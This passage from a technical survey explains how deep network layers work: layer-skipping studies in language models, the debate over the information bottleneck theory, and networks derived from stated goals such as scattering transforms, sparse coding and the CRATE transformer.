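Something similar happens in language models. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, which had little effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but a larger effect on mathematics. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that models with deleted or inserted layers scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test.

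Which layers are skipped also matters. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in hidden tokens. The model kept 94% of its original GSM8K score when the selection method avoided consecutive layers, and 40% when it allowed them. On HumanEval, the model kept 60% and 8% of its original score, respectively.

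We also can't add up the effects of separate removals. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second-pass contributions one layer at a time gave increases in loss that added up to 0.0533 per token, but removing them all together raised the loss by only 0.0134. Each separate removal leaves the other repetitions active, so it doesn't measure the layer's effect when they are removed too.

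### How language models use their later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined how layers affect one another, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. They recorded the vector each layer adds, then skipped a layer and measured the relative change in each later layer's vector, |c − c′|/|c|, where c is the vector the later layer normally adds and c′ is the one it adds after the skip.

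Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less but still affected the prediction of the current token. Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. For most layers in the second half, there was almost no effect, so these layers don't seem to compute intermediate results that the model uses later.

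Csordás and colleagues also applied the output layer to the vectors inside the model, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle layer onwards, these predictions rapidly became more like the final one. The researchers conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

If later layers built on intermediate results, a model might rely more on those layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with math problems of varying difficulty and questions that required combining different numbers of facts, using 20 examples at each level. The average layer number, weighted by the size of each layer's effect, did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

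Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside Qwen 2.5 14B from those inside the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. They infer that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. This evidence is limited, because a linear map can succeed when two layers contain similar information, even if the models computed it differently.

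#### What might cause the pattern

Part of the decline in later layers' influence may come from the way transformers add vectors. Suppose each block adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the running total. After four blocks, the total has length 2, so the next vector is half as long as the total. After 64 blocks, the total has length 8, and the next vector is an eighth as long. Training could compensate by increasing the later weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. This explanation is incomplete because it predicts a gradual decline, whereas Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

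The training task may matter too. In LLaDA-8B, which learns to fill in hidden tokens, the layers that could be skipped with least damage were mostly in the first 40–60% of the network, whereas in Llama 3.1 70B, which learns to predict the next token, the second half had less influence on later computation. But the researchers also measured different effects, which may account for some of the difference.

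Csordás and colleagues tried to separate the effects of task and architecture by training small models on mathematics problems. Models that didn't have to predict the question used more of their layers to produce the answer. So did models that apply the same layers repeatedly, even when they had to predict the question. Both task and architecture therefore seem to affect how a model uses its depth, but this comparison used only four example problems.

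## Whether layers discard information about the input

Training brings a layer's outputs for images of the same class closer together. If the layer made those outputs identical, it would discard everything about an image except its class. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that deep networks do well on new data because training makes their layers discard irrelevant information. They tested this with mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, but their results depended on how they rounded the layers' outputs.

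### Mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x).

The unit is the bit, and the entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the value. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information between an input X and a layer's output T is the amount by which knowing T reduces the uncertainty about X:

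I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t)·log₂[p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))].

Here H(X|T) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know T.

In the hand-built exclusive-or network, the hidden layer outputs (0, 0) when both inputs are 0, (1, 0) when exactly one is 1, and (2, 1) when both are. Only the output (1, 0) leaves the input uncertain, because it doesn't show which of the two is 1. That output occurs half the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(X|T) is 0.5 bits and I(X;T) is 1.5 bits. The right answer takes only 1 bit. The layer's other half bit distinguishes the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), which isn't necessary for computing the answer.

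### The information bottleneck

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a good layer keeps what predicts the label Y and drops the rest. It should make

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

as small as possible, where β sets the value of a bit about the label relative to the cost of a bit about the input. With β = 2, a layer that passes both exclusive-or inputs on unchanged scores 2 − 2 = 0. The hand-built hidden layer scores −0.5, and a layer that outputs only the answer scores −1, which is the best possible. Later layers can't recover information about the label that an earlier one has lost, so each layer has to be selective.

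Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression, meaning a reduction in I(X;T), is necessary for generalisation. They relied on a bound on the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples. For a fixed number of classes, the error is at most of order K/√n, where K is the effective number of different outputs the layer produces, about 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit the layer keeps about the input doubles K, so the same guarantee requires four times as many examples. The bound describes the worst case, so a network that keeps more information may still generalise well without this guarantee.

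### The experiment with two phases

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a small network with 12 binary inputs, five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units, and two output units for two classes. All 4,096 input patterns were equally likely. To estimate the mutual information, they divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. They then plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label during training.

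At first both quantities rose, which they called fitting. Then came a much longer compression phase, in which the information about the input fell.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of the examples at each step. Early in training, the gradients from different samples mostly point in similar directions, so the weights move in a consistent direction. Once the error is small, the gradients mostly point in different directions and the weights move randomly. They argued that this random movement erases details of the input that aren't needed to predict the labels.

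They also used it to explain why depth helps. In their account, the time a layer needs to compress its input this way grows exponentially with the amount of information it has to discard. If discarding b bits takes 2ᵇ steps, one layer needs 512 steps to discard nine bits, while three layers that each discard three bits need only 3 × 8 = 24 steps in total. The main benefit of hidden layers would then be faster training.

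### Three objections

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the range between the smallest and largest outputs into 100 bins to estimate the information. The information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST and when they estimated the information in other ways.

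A single unit that computes tanh(wx) shows why. If x is Gaussian with variance 1 and w is 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins and carry about 4.9 bits. If w is 100, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, and the binned output carries little more than the sign of x, which is 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so tanh units end up in this state. ReLU levels off only on one side, so larger weights spread its positive outputs over more bins.

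The second objection was that compression did not track generalisation. Saxe and colleagues found networks in all four combinations:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network, some linear networks | other linear networks |

The third objection was that randomness in training does not cause the compression. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with the exact gradient over all the examples, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. In ReLU networks, the gradients went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing without any compression. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because diffusion, the random wandering of the weights, makes them hard to predict from one training run to the next, whereas I(X;T) measures how well the output of one particular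 network identifies its input. The explanation of why depth helps also relied on diffusion causing compression, so it loses its basis too.

### What the plots measured

A more basic difficulty is that I(X;T) is generally infinite when the inputs are continuous. A trained network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input, and an exact real number has infinitely many digits, which the layer's output can preserve in full.

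For a finite set of inputs, I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and a layer's output, is finite but hardly ever changes. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that with a strictly increasing non-linearity such as tanh, almost every choice of weights gives each input a different output, even in a narrow layer. The output then identifies the input, so I(X;T) equals the input's entropy, H(X), which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns at every stage of training. ReLU can merge inputs, but even with random weights, a ReLU layer's input can be recovered exactly from its output if the layer is wide enough.

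Binning can produce apparent compression even with only three inputs. Suppose x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and a unit outputs tanh(wx). The three outputs differ for every positive weight w, so the true mutual information between x and the output is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The last three columns give the binned estimate in bits for different bin widths.

| Weight | Outputs | Width 0.5 | Width 0.1 | Width 0.0001 |
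|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0997, 0.1974, 0.2913 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.4621, 0.7616, 0.9051 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.9640, 0.9993, 0.99999 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

As the weight grows, the information measured with the widest bins rises and then falls, which resembles fitting followed by compression. With the middle width it only falls, and with the narrowest it doesn't change.

The same thing happens in the original network. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly before applying tanh instead of after, the bins became much narrower near −1 and 1, and compression disappeared from most layers. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It fell only in the last and smallest layers near the end of training, when the outputs were too close to −1 or 1 for the computer to store the difference.

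Adding imaginary noise to the outputs, another common way to get a finite value, has a similar problem. In the linear network w₂w₁x, where x is Gaussian with variance 1, adding noise of variance 1 to the hidden unit for the calculation gives ½·log₂(1 + w₁²) bits of information about x. That is 1.66 bits when w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, but 0.5 bits when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, even though both networks compute 3x and so generalise identically.

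### The reply, and networks with real noise

Researchers disagreed about the theory at the time. Communications of the ACM quoted Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who thought it might be wrong and in any case could not explain the puzzles of deep networks, and Stefano Soatto of UCLA, who called Tishby's ideas "substantially correct".

Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that their critics had estimated the information poorly. This doesn't answer the whole critique, because Saxe and colleagues had also studied linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly for a given amount of noise. In the lecture abstract *Information Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Tishby later announced an "input-compression bound" on generalisation. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, supervised by Tishby, still describes training as having two phases. It also calculates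 the information for infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, and finds that compression of the input contributes to generalisation in that setting. That result applies to the collection as a whole, while the dispute was about single networks.

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. Because the noise is part of the network, I(X;T) measures how distinguishable inputs are to later layers. Small amounts of noise barely increased errors. On MNIST, a network without noise made about 50 errors, and one with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made about 51.

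In a noisy tanh version of the original network, I(X;T) did rise and then fall. Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to the clustering of inputs from the same class. They illustrated this with a single noisy tanh unit that learns to separate the input 3 from −3, −1 and 1. As its weight grows, the four outputs first move apart. The outputs for the three inputs in the same class then crowd together near −1 until the noise hides the differences between them, and I(X;T) drops each time two groups of outputs merge.

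They also showed that the binned estimates in ordinary networks rise and fall with clustering. The original plots therefore reflected real clustering in the layers rather than a loss of information. The noisy ReLU networks again showed almost no compression.

Even with noise added to the network, compression did not go with better generalisation. In the noisy tanh network, the loss on new data began to rise after about 3,200 passes through the training data, while two of the layers were still compressing. A version with constrained weights hardly compressed, but its loss on new data did not rise, and its accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network.

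### Networks with on-off units

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided noise and arbitrary bins by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has 1,024 possible outputs, so I(X;T) is at most 10 bits.

The information a layer carries about the input can still be hard to estimate. A layer of 20 on-off units has about a million possible outputs, so nearly every one of 10,000 test images may produce a different one. The estimate then stays near log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value is. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 images are enough for about ten on-off units, and that some earlier studies used layers far too wide for their data.

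They trained 375 networks on four data sets and found compression in all their experiments. In a large majority, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one MNIST network it fell almost to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the last hidden layer had come to use about one pattern per digit. But the timing did not always fit the theory. In the runs they show in detail, the information was highest after the first pass through the data, so it didn't rise before it fell. One network trained on CIFAR-10 compressed early, before it had learned much about the labels.

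They then compared the final information with accuracy on new data, across different random starts and different penalties on large weights. They excluded two layers that were too wide to measure reliably, giving 17 comparisons. Less information went with significantly better accuracy in four comparisons and significantly worse accuracy in ten. The other three showed no significant relation. One likely reason is that I(X;T) falls both when a layer drops irrelevant details and when it fails to learn the task.

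### Measuring something else

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced the quantity itself. They use synergy, the information that inputs give about a target only when taken together. For N inputs, they define it as

I(X;Y) − (1/N)·Σ[I(X without xᵢ;Y) + I(xᵢ;Y)].

In exclusive-or, neither input alone provides any information about the output, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If the output equals x₁, the synergy is 0.

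Westphal and colleagues found compression with all five non-linearities they tried, including ReLU, when they used a measure built on synergy, but only with tanh when they used the standard measure. They also argue that functions with more synergy generalise better. Among image networks of 20 to 110 layers, those that combined the image more synergistically with random changes such as cropping had a smaller gap between training and test performance (correlation −0.79). These findings may be useful, but they don't confirm the original claim, because a different quantity is falling. Westphal and colleagues still estimate information by binning, which they defend as a practical way to follow trends.

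In 2023, Kawaguchi and colleagues formally related the original quantity, I(X;T), to a bound on the generalisation gap. This gives the idea a better foundation than the early experiments did. But like the bound Tishby and Zaslavsky used, it doesn't show that networks with high I(X;T) generalise badly.

### How much of the claim survives

The claims that training generally has two phases and that networks must compress in order to generalise have both failed. The narrower claim that networks can learn to ignore parts of the input that don't matter for the task has held up better. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the answer. The hidden layer's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning from the other 30. According to *Layer-wise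 Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can also compress if the task contains irrelevant information.

Researchers still use the framework, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies it to the training of language models. The framework may be more useful for designing networks than for explaining existing ones. Saxe and colleagues suggest that engineers could add a penalty on I(X;T) to the training loss in networks with built-in noise or coarsely rounded outputs, where I(X;T) is finite. Engineers would then be encouraging compression deliberately, and an experiment could compare networks trained with and without the penalty.

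## Networks whose layers are derived from a stated goal

Some theorists build a goal into the layers themselves, rather than adding a penalty on I(X;T) to the training loss, which leaves the form of the layers unchanged. They state what a layer should achieve, derive a linear map and a non-linearity that achieve it, and compare the resulting network with a trained one. Three goals have led to layers that resemble those of ordinary networks: ignoring small shifts of an image, describing an input as a combination of a few parts, and compressing groups of data while keeping the groups apart. The evidence that the layers of ordinary trained networks serve these goals is much weaker.

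### Ignoring small shifts

If a handwritten 3 moves two pixels to the left, it is still a 3, but many of the pixels change. In *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011), Stéphane Mallat constructed a representation that hardly changes when an image shifts or bends slightly, yet keeps fine detail. Each layer of this scattering transform filters its input with fixed wavelets, which are short wave patterns whose values add up to zero, and takes the modulus (absolute value) of each result. The layer outputs local averages of these values and passes the values themselves to the next layer.

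The example below shows what each operation does. Each signal has eight numbers arranged in a circle, and the filter subtracts each number's left neighbor from it. Wavelets used in practice are smoother and come in many sizes and directions.

| Step | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Filter | 1 −1 0 0 1 −1 0 0 | 1 −1 1 −1 0 0 0 0 |
| Average of the filtered signal | 0 | 0 |
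| Modulus | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Average of the modulus | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Filter the modulus again | 1 0 −1 0 1 0 −1 0 | 1 0 0 0 −1 0 0 0 |
| Average of the second modulus | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Shifting signal A by one place moves its non-zero entries to places that held zeros, so the squared distance between A and its shifted copy is 4, as large as if they had nothing in common. But the shift doesn't change any of the averages. The modulus is necessary because without it the filtered signal would average to zero for every input. Averaging the modulus gives 0.5 for both A and B, so this average can't distinguish them. The second layer filters the modulus before averaging it, which recovers the difference in their spacing.

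Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, show the same effect with two very different images that have equal first-layer averages but different second-layer averages. They also derive the modulus from the goal. If a non-linearity preserves the size of every signal, never moves two signals farther apart, and gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a deformation, then under a mild smoothness condition it must be the modulus, apart from a constant factor of size 1.

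Wavelets are also a consequence of the goal. The sizes of the long waves in a signal's Fourier transform don't change when the signal shifts. But squeezing a signal by 1% turns a wave with 1,000 cycles into one with about 1,010, which is a different entry in the list. A wavelet is short and responds to a range of frequencies, so a small change of frequency has little effect on it. For scattering, a deformation changes the output by at most

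C · m · |x| · (largest displacement / window width + largest local stretching),

where m is the number of layers, |x| is the size of the image and C is a constant. A two-pixel shift with a window of 32 pixels makes the first term in the brackets 1/16 and the second zero.

The theory can also be used to choose a sensible depth. For photographs and a 32-pixel window, plain local averages hold 44.6% of the signal's energy (its sum of squares), the first layer's outputs hold 45.3%, the second's 8.9% and the third's 0.6%. Bruna and Mallat therefore use only two layers.

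#### How far fixed filters go

On MNIST, a standard classifier trained on the scattering outputs had an error rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.53% for a convolutional network that had learned all its filters. The advantage was greater with little training data. With 300 training images, the best scattering error rate was 4.7%, compared with 7.2% for the convolutional network. Handwritten digits suit the method because they vary mostly by small shifts and deformations.

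Photographs of different kinds of chair vary in ways that no simple deformation describes. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), from Mallat's group, acknowledges that trained networks are much more accurate on ImageNet than scattering or any other predefined representation. Adding one learned matrix and a sparse code to the scattering outputs gave higher accuracy than AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012.

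Other hybrids learn more of the network. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) replaced the early layers of a trained image network with scattering and learned ten layers on top. The right label was missing from the hybrid's five best guesses for 11.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 11.1% for an 18-layer network of similar size. Fixed wavelets can therefore replace learned filters in the early layers with little loss of accuracy. This doesn't show that the learned layers also compute something like scattering.

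*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), from Mallat's group, uses ReLUs on wavelet outputs to move the class means apart, and soft thresholding, which shrinks numbers towards zero, to reduce the variation within each class.

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, asked what such hybrids learn. Their networks kept the wavelets fixed and learned only how to mix the channels, the outputs of different filters at the same position. After training the networks on CIFAR-10, they summarised each layer's weights by a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the weights vary in each direction. They then drew new Gaussian random weights with the same covariances, rotated to fit the preceding layer. If the layers were wide enough, the new networks were about as accurate as the trained ones. The covariances therefore capture most of what training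 achieved in these networks, and the exact values of individual weights matter little. Guth and colleagues consider this Gaussian model too restrictive for trained networks in general.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) also fixes the wavelets, and sets the initial channel weights from unlabelled images before training with labels.

### Describing an input with few parts

Sparse coding starts from a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, are patterns of length 1. The goal is to write an input x as a sum of a few atoms, x ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If the entries of z can't be negative, we can look for the z that minimises

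½|x − Dz|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term measures the error, and λ is the price of using an atom.

A standard method called iterative soft thresholding improves z in two stages. It first takes a gradient step on the error, which gives z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) for a step size η. It then accounts for the price. For a single number a, the z ≥ 0 that minimises ½(z − a)² + λz is a − λ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which is ReLU(a − λ). Putting the stages together gives

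z′ = ReLU((I − ηDᵀD)z + ηDᵀx − ηλ).

This is a layer with weights I − ηDᵀD and biases −ηλ, plus a direct connection from the input. If z starts at 0 and η = 1, the first step is ReLU(Dᵀx − λ), which is an ordinary ReLU layer.

Take the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let x be twice the first atom, so that the true code is (2, 0). With λ = 0.8 and η = 1, the steps give

(1.2, 0.4), then (0.96, 0), then (1.2, 0),

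and further steps change nothing. The first layer wrongly uses the second atom because the two atoms overlap. The second layer removes it, since the first atom already accounts for the overlap. The final value is 1.2 instead of 2 because of the price λ.

In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun turned this procedure into a trainable network called LISTA. Each layer performs one step, and the network learns the matrices from data instead of calculating them from D.

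#### When an ordinary forward pass finds the code

Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, extended the idea to a whole network. They assume that an image is a sparse combination of atoms, x = D₁z₁, that its code is a sparse combination of further atoms, z₁ = D₂z₂, and so on. Estimating the codes by one thresholding step each gives

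ReLU(D₂ᵀ ReLU(D₁ᵀx − β₁) − β₂),

which is exactly the forward pass of a ReLU network with biases −β₁ and −β₂.

Their theorems depend on the mutual coherence μ of each matrix, the largest overlap |dᵢ·dⱼ| between two different atoms. If the number of non-zero entries in every code is below

½(1 + 1/μ),

only one set of codes fits the image. For convolutional layers, this limit applies separately to the entries that affect each small patch, so a large image can use many atoms in total. With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, or five atoms per patch.

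The forward pass needs a stricter condition to find which entries are non-zero. Even without noise, the limit for the first layer falls to

½(1 + (1/μ) · smallest entry / largest entry),

where the ratio compares the sizes of the non-zero entries. If the smallest is a fifth of the largest, μ = 0.1 allows only one atom per patch. The thresholds must also have suitable values. In the two-atom example, any threshold between 1.2 and 2 would have selected the right atom in one step. When the conditions hold, the error in each code stays below a known bound, but the error from one layer tightens the condition for the next.

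Papyan and colleagues prove this for a version of ReLU that also keeps large negative numbers. They point out that the forward pass can't recover the codes exactly, even from a noiseless image, and propose solving the full sparse coding problem at each layer instead. Hard thresholding, which leaves large numbers unchanged, also does better in their analysis than ReLU, which shrinks them. They suggest that people use ReLU because the output of hard thresholding jumps at the threshold, which may make training harder. If so, the goal of sparse coding doesn't fully explain the choice of non-linearity.

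The theorems assume that images have sparse codes and that the matrices have low coherence. They don't prove that photographs and trained weights meet these conditions, and the experiments meant to verify the theory use signals constructed to fit the model.

### Compressing groups and keeping them apart

Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, took their goal from data compression. Put n vectors with d entries each into the columns of a matrix Z. The coding rate,

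R(Z) = ½ · log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) · ZZᵀ),

is roughly the number of bits per vector needed to store them with an error of ε. The determinant grows as the vectors spread over more directions. The rate reduction is the coding rate of all the data minus the average coding rate of the separate classes. It is large if each class occupies few directions and different classes occupy different ones.

For example, two classes might each contain two identical vectors of length 1, with ε² = 0.1. If the classes are perpendicular, coding all the data together takes 3.46 bits per vector and coding each class separately takes 2.20, so the rate reduction is 1.26 bits. If both classes point in the same direction, coding all the data together also takes 2.20 bits, so the rate reduction is zero.

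A ReduNet layer moves each vector a small step uphill on this measure:

z′ = z + η · (gradient of the rate reduction).

Adding the gradient step to z gives the skip connection of a residual network. When the classes of the data are known, the gradient is a sum of matrices multiplied by z, and these matrices can be computed directly from the data. Chan and colleagues can therefore calculate the weights one layer at a time without training, and can fine-tune them afterwards. The non-linearity comes from having to estimate the class of a new input.

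The calculation takes a lot of computation because it involves inverting matrices, and nobody had made ReduNet competitive on large data sets by 2023. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) modifies the network to use a closer approximation to the true coding rate, updated at every step.

#### A transformer derived from compression

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, changed the goal so that its steps resemble transformer layers. They call the result CRATE. It replaces the classes with K learned subspaces, which are flat sets of directions U₁ to U_K, and adds a penalty on non-zero entries. The goal is to make

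R(Z) − (sum of the coding rates within the K subspaces) − λ · (sum of the absolute entries of Z)

as large as possible, where the columns of Z are now the tokens of one text or image.

Each layer has two parts. The first compresses the tokens within the subspaces. Its main operation is

(UₖᵀZ) · softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)),

where softmax turns each token's similarities to the others into positive weights that add up to 1. This is an attention head, except that it uses one matrix where an ordinary transformer learns three. The second part is a step of iterative soft thresholding, and it takes the place of the transformer's fully connected layers.

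The attention formula is some distance from the exact gradient:

1. The gradient contains the inverse of I + A for each subspace, where A holds the scaled similarities between tokens. Yu and colleagues replace the inverse with I − A. For a single number this works well at 0.1, where it gives 0.9 instead of 0.909, but badly at 3, where it gives −2 instead of 0.25.
2. They then apply softmax to the similarities, so that each token draws mainly on similar tokens.
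3. The derived step ends by multiplying by the matrices Uₖ again. They replace these with a freely trained matrix because it makes training much faster.

After these changes, nothing guarantees that a layer improves the objective, so Yu and colleagues tested whether layers do so on ImageNet images. In trained CRATE models, the tokens became more compressed and sparser at most layers, though they became less sparse at the last one. Untrained models did not achieve this effectively, so the layers need training as well as the right form. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on the approach, also presents these measurements as its evidence that CRATE works as designed.

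#### Results on images and text

CRATE works on real tasks but does worse than ordinary transformers. The table gives the number of parameters in brackets.

| Test | CRATE | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70.8% (23 million) | 72.4% (22 million) |
| ImageNet accuracy, layers trained without labels | 67.4% (23 million) | 75.6% (22 million) |
| GLUE, a set of language tests, average score | 74.4 (61 million) | 77.5 (41 million) |
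| Loss in predicting the next token (lower is better) | 4.61 (60 million) | 4.25 (64 million) |

The last gap means CRATE typically assigned the correct token a probability about 30% lower. Making CRATE larger improved its ImageNet accuracy only a little. The largest CRATE model, with 78 million parameters, reached 71.3%, while an ordinary transformer with 6 million reached 71.5%.

In the first version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), Yu and colleagues reply that they chose the simplest design at every point and were not trying to match heavily engineered models. They have also cited a 2024 follow-up that significantly improved CRATE-like models on vision tasks. These replies are reasonable for a young method, but a gap in performance may also mean that ordinary transformers do something useful that the stated goal leaves out. *PRISM* (2026) derives another transformer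 from rate reduction, which it treats as a way to separate signal from noise.

CRATE is easier to interpret in one respect: even when it is trained only to classify images, its attention often outlines the main object, which seldom happens in ordinary transformers trained the same way. Some of its attention heads respond to animals' legs and others to ears. Yu and colleagues found these heads by inspecting them by hand, as people do with ordinary networks, because the derivation implies that a head represents a subspace but doesn't determine which subspace it will learn.

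### Whether resemblance explains a trained network

A trained network may not do what a similar derived network does. The hand-built exclusive-or network shows why. Its hidden layer has the form ReLU(Dᵀx − β), so we can describe it as a thresholding step for sparse coding. But both its units have incoming weights (1, 1), so the two atoms are identical and their coherence is 1. Papyan and colleagues' limit is then ½(1 + 1) = 1, which permits no non-zero entries, so their theorem doesn't apply to this layer. Any ReLU layer has this form, including one with random weights, so the form can't be evidence of what training has produced.

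In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) call an interpretation generic if it applies to an architecture whatever its weights, and specific if it depends on the particular weights. They class the sparse coding account of convolutional networks and the rate reduction account of transformers as generic. Training can move the weights far from any values that implement the original algorithm, a problem they call the algorithmic alignment gap.

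Yu and colleagues distinguish two processes in response to the objection that CRATE's weights are still trained. When CRATE processes an input, its layers optimise the objective for the current subspaces and atoms, while training finds subspaces and atoms that suit the data. This gives every matrix a known role, which is an improvement over an ordinary transformer, but it is still a generic interpretation in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

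If several objectives lead to nearly the same layer, finding that layer in a trained model supports all of them about equally. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attention already has several competing interpretations, and *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) lists four earlier works that interpret transformers as procedures for solving optimisation problems.

Predictions about the weights or outputs are more informative. CRATE's derivation predicts that the three matrices of an attention head should be the same, but ordinary transformers learn them separately and score higher than CRATE at similar sizes. Rate reduction also favours classes that spread out within their subspaces, whereas neural collapse shrinks each class to a point. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, but note that collapse concerns whole images while their goal concerns tokens,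 so the conflict may be partly one of scale. Still, ordinary classifiers that collapse are evidently not maximising rate reduction in their last hidden layer.

Zhang and colleagues propose closing the alignment gap during training. They set a convolutional network's initial weights so that it computes the scattering transform exactly, then fine-tune it with a penalty on how far the weights move. Under a stability condition, they prove a bound on the generalisation gap proportional to this distance divided by √M, where M is the number of training examples. Halving the distance therefore gives the same bound with a quarter of the examples.

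With very little training data, the fine-tuned network beat the fixed scattering transform, a scattering hybrid and a randomly initialised copy of itself on four datasets of textures, satellite images and photographs of materials. With more data, the hybrid did better on the photographs that least resembled textures. The filters still looked like wavelets after fine-tuning, so the original explanation remained roughly true of the trained weights. This is stronger evidence than resemblance alone, but it applies only to networks that people deliberately kept close to a known algorithm.

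*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* trains transformers under the constraint that successive layers reduce the loss. The resulting layers make steady progress on the task, but many algorithms could make the same progress, so the constraint on their behaviour doesn't identify which one the model uses.
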